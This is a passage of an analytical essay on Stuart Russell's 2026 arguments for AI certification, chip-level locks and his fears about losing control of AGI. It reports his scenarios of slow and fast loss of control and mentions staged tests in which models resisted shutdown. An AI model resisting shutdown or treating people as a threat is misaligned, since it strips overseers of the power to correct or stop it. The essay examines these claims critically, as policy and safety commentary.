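That September Amodei had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower progress. Russell told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that this was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted a barrier across the road, which a company could pass only by showing that its system had the necessary safety properties, as makers of aircraft and medicines must do for their products. He added that Amodei was really calling for this too, so he disagreed with the essay's emphasis more than its content. In the October interview, as InternetUA reports it, he was more critical of Anthropic and called for compulsory government certification.

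Russell's demand would be much stricter than the comparison with aircraft makes it sound. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers calculate this rate from the known failure rates of the parts and the ways they can combine, rather than by flying for billions of hours. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for a large neural network, so a certifier would have to rely on tests. To be 95% confident that a system does something disastrous in fewer than one in a million uses, the certifier would need about three million uses without a disaster (−ln 0.05 divided by the rate). Even then, the result would hold only if the system behaved the same way outside the test. Taken literally, Russell's rule would therefore stop the release of the most capable models until somebody finds a better method. He would probably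 accept that, but a company that supports "certification" may mean something much easier.

Russell found it disappointing that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed with Amodei, and that President Trump regarded the risks as a hoax. Other opponents of restraints on AI say that American rules would let China win. Russell answered at a summit reported by Mint that China is already stricter, because its AI companies need licences and must pass government tests. He also cited the ban on CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, to NDTV as proof that rivals can agree on a common danger. The comparison is imperfect because manufacturers had substitutes for CFCs, whereas nobody has a safe substitute for a superintelligent machine.

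Russell told ERR that publishing AI models for anyone to download could amount to handing billions of people a weapon, because users can remove the safeguards. Since nobody can stop software from spreading, he wants chip makers to build in locks that prevent their chips from running dangerous systems. This would be easier to enforce than a software ban because few companies make the most advanced chips, but whoever controlled the locks would have a great deal of power over everyone else's computing.

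### Power over more capable machines

At the summit, Russell estimated that AGI was one to four years away. In his Dulwich talk, he had imagined aliens arriving in thirty to fifty years. To support the new estimate, he said an OpenAI system had recently solved 400 of 4,000 important mathematical problems in a few days. Machines can check their work in mathematics, so success there may not carry over quickly to work they can't check.

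He sounded no more hopeful about control in another interview, with NDTV. He said he had long asked how people could "retain power forever over entities more powerful than human beings", and that a positive answer seemed extraordinarily difficult to find. He described a slow way to lose control, the gradual handover of work he had already warned about, and a fast way, in which machines decide that people are a threat. As an example of the fast way, he suggested that machines with a better grasp of physics might turn off the sun for a few days. No known physics allows this. He meant that people can't foresee what a much cleverer opponent would do, but such examples make it easier for OpenAI's lawyers to call him alarmist.

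He also said that observation and measurement show that today's systems have a very strong instinct for self-preservation. Researchers have seen models resist being shut down in staged tests, but those tests can't establish an instinct, and his argument doesn't depend on one, as the parcel machine shows.

*Human Compatible* gave a positive answer to his question about power by proposing machines that stay correctable because they are unsure what people want. His bleaker tone in 2026 could mean that he has lost confidence in this answer, and the work on hidden information gives him some reason to. But his complaint about chatbots and his call for a different foundation suggest that he still believes in the design and is bleaker because he sees companies building something else.
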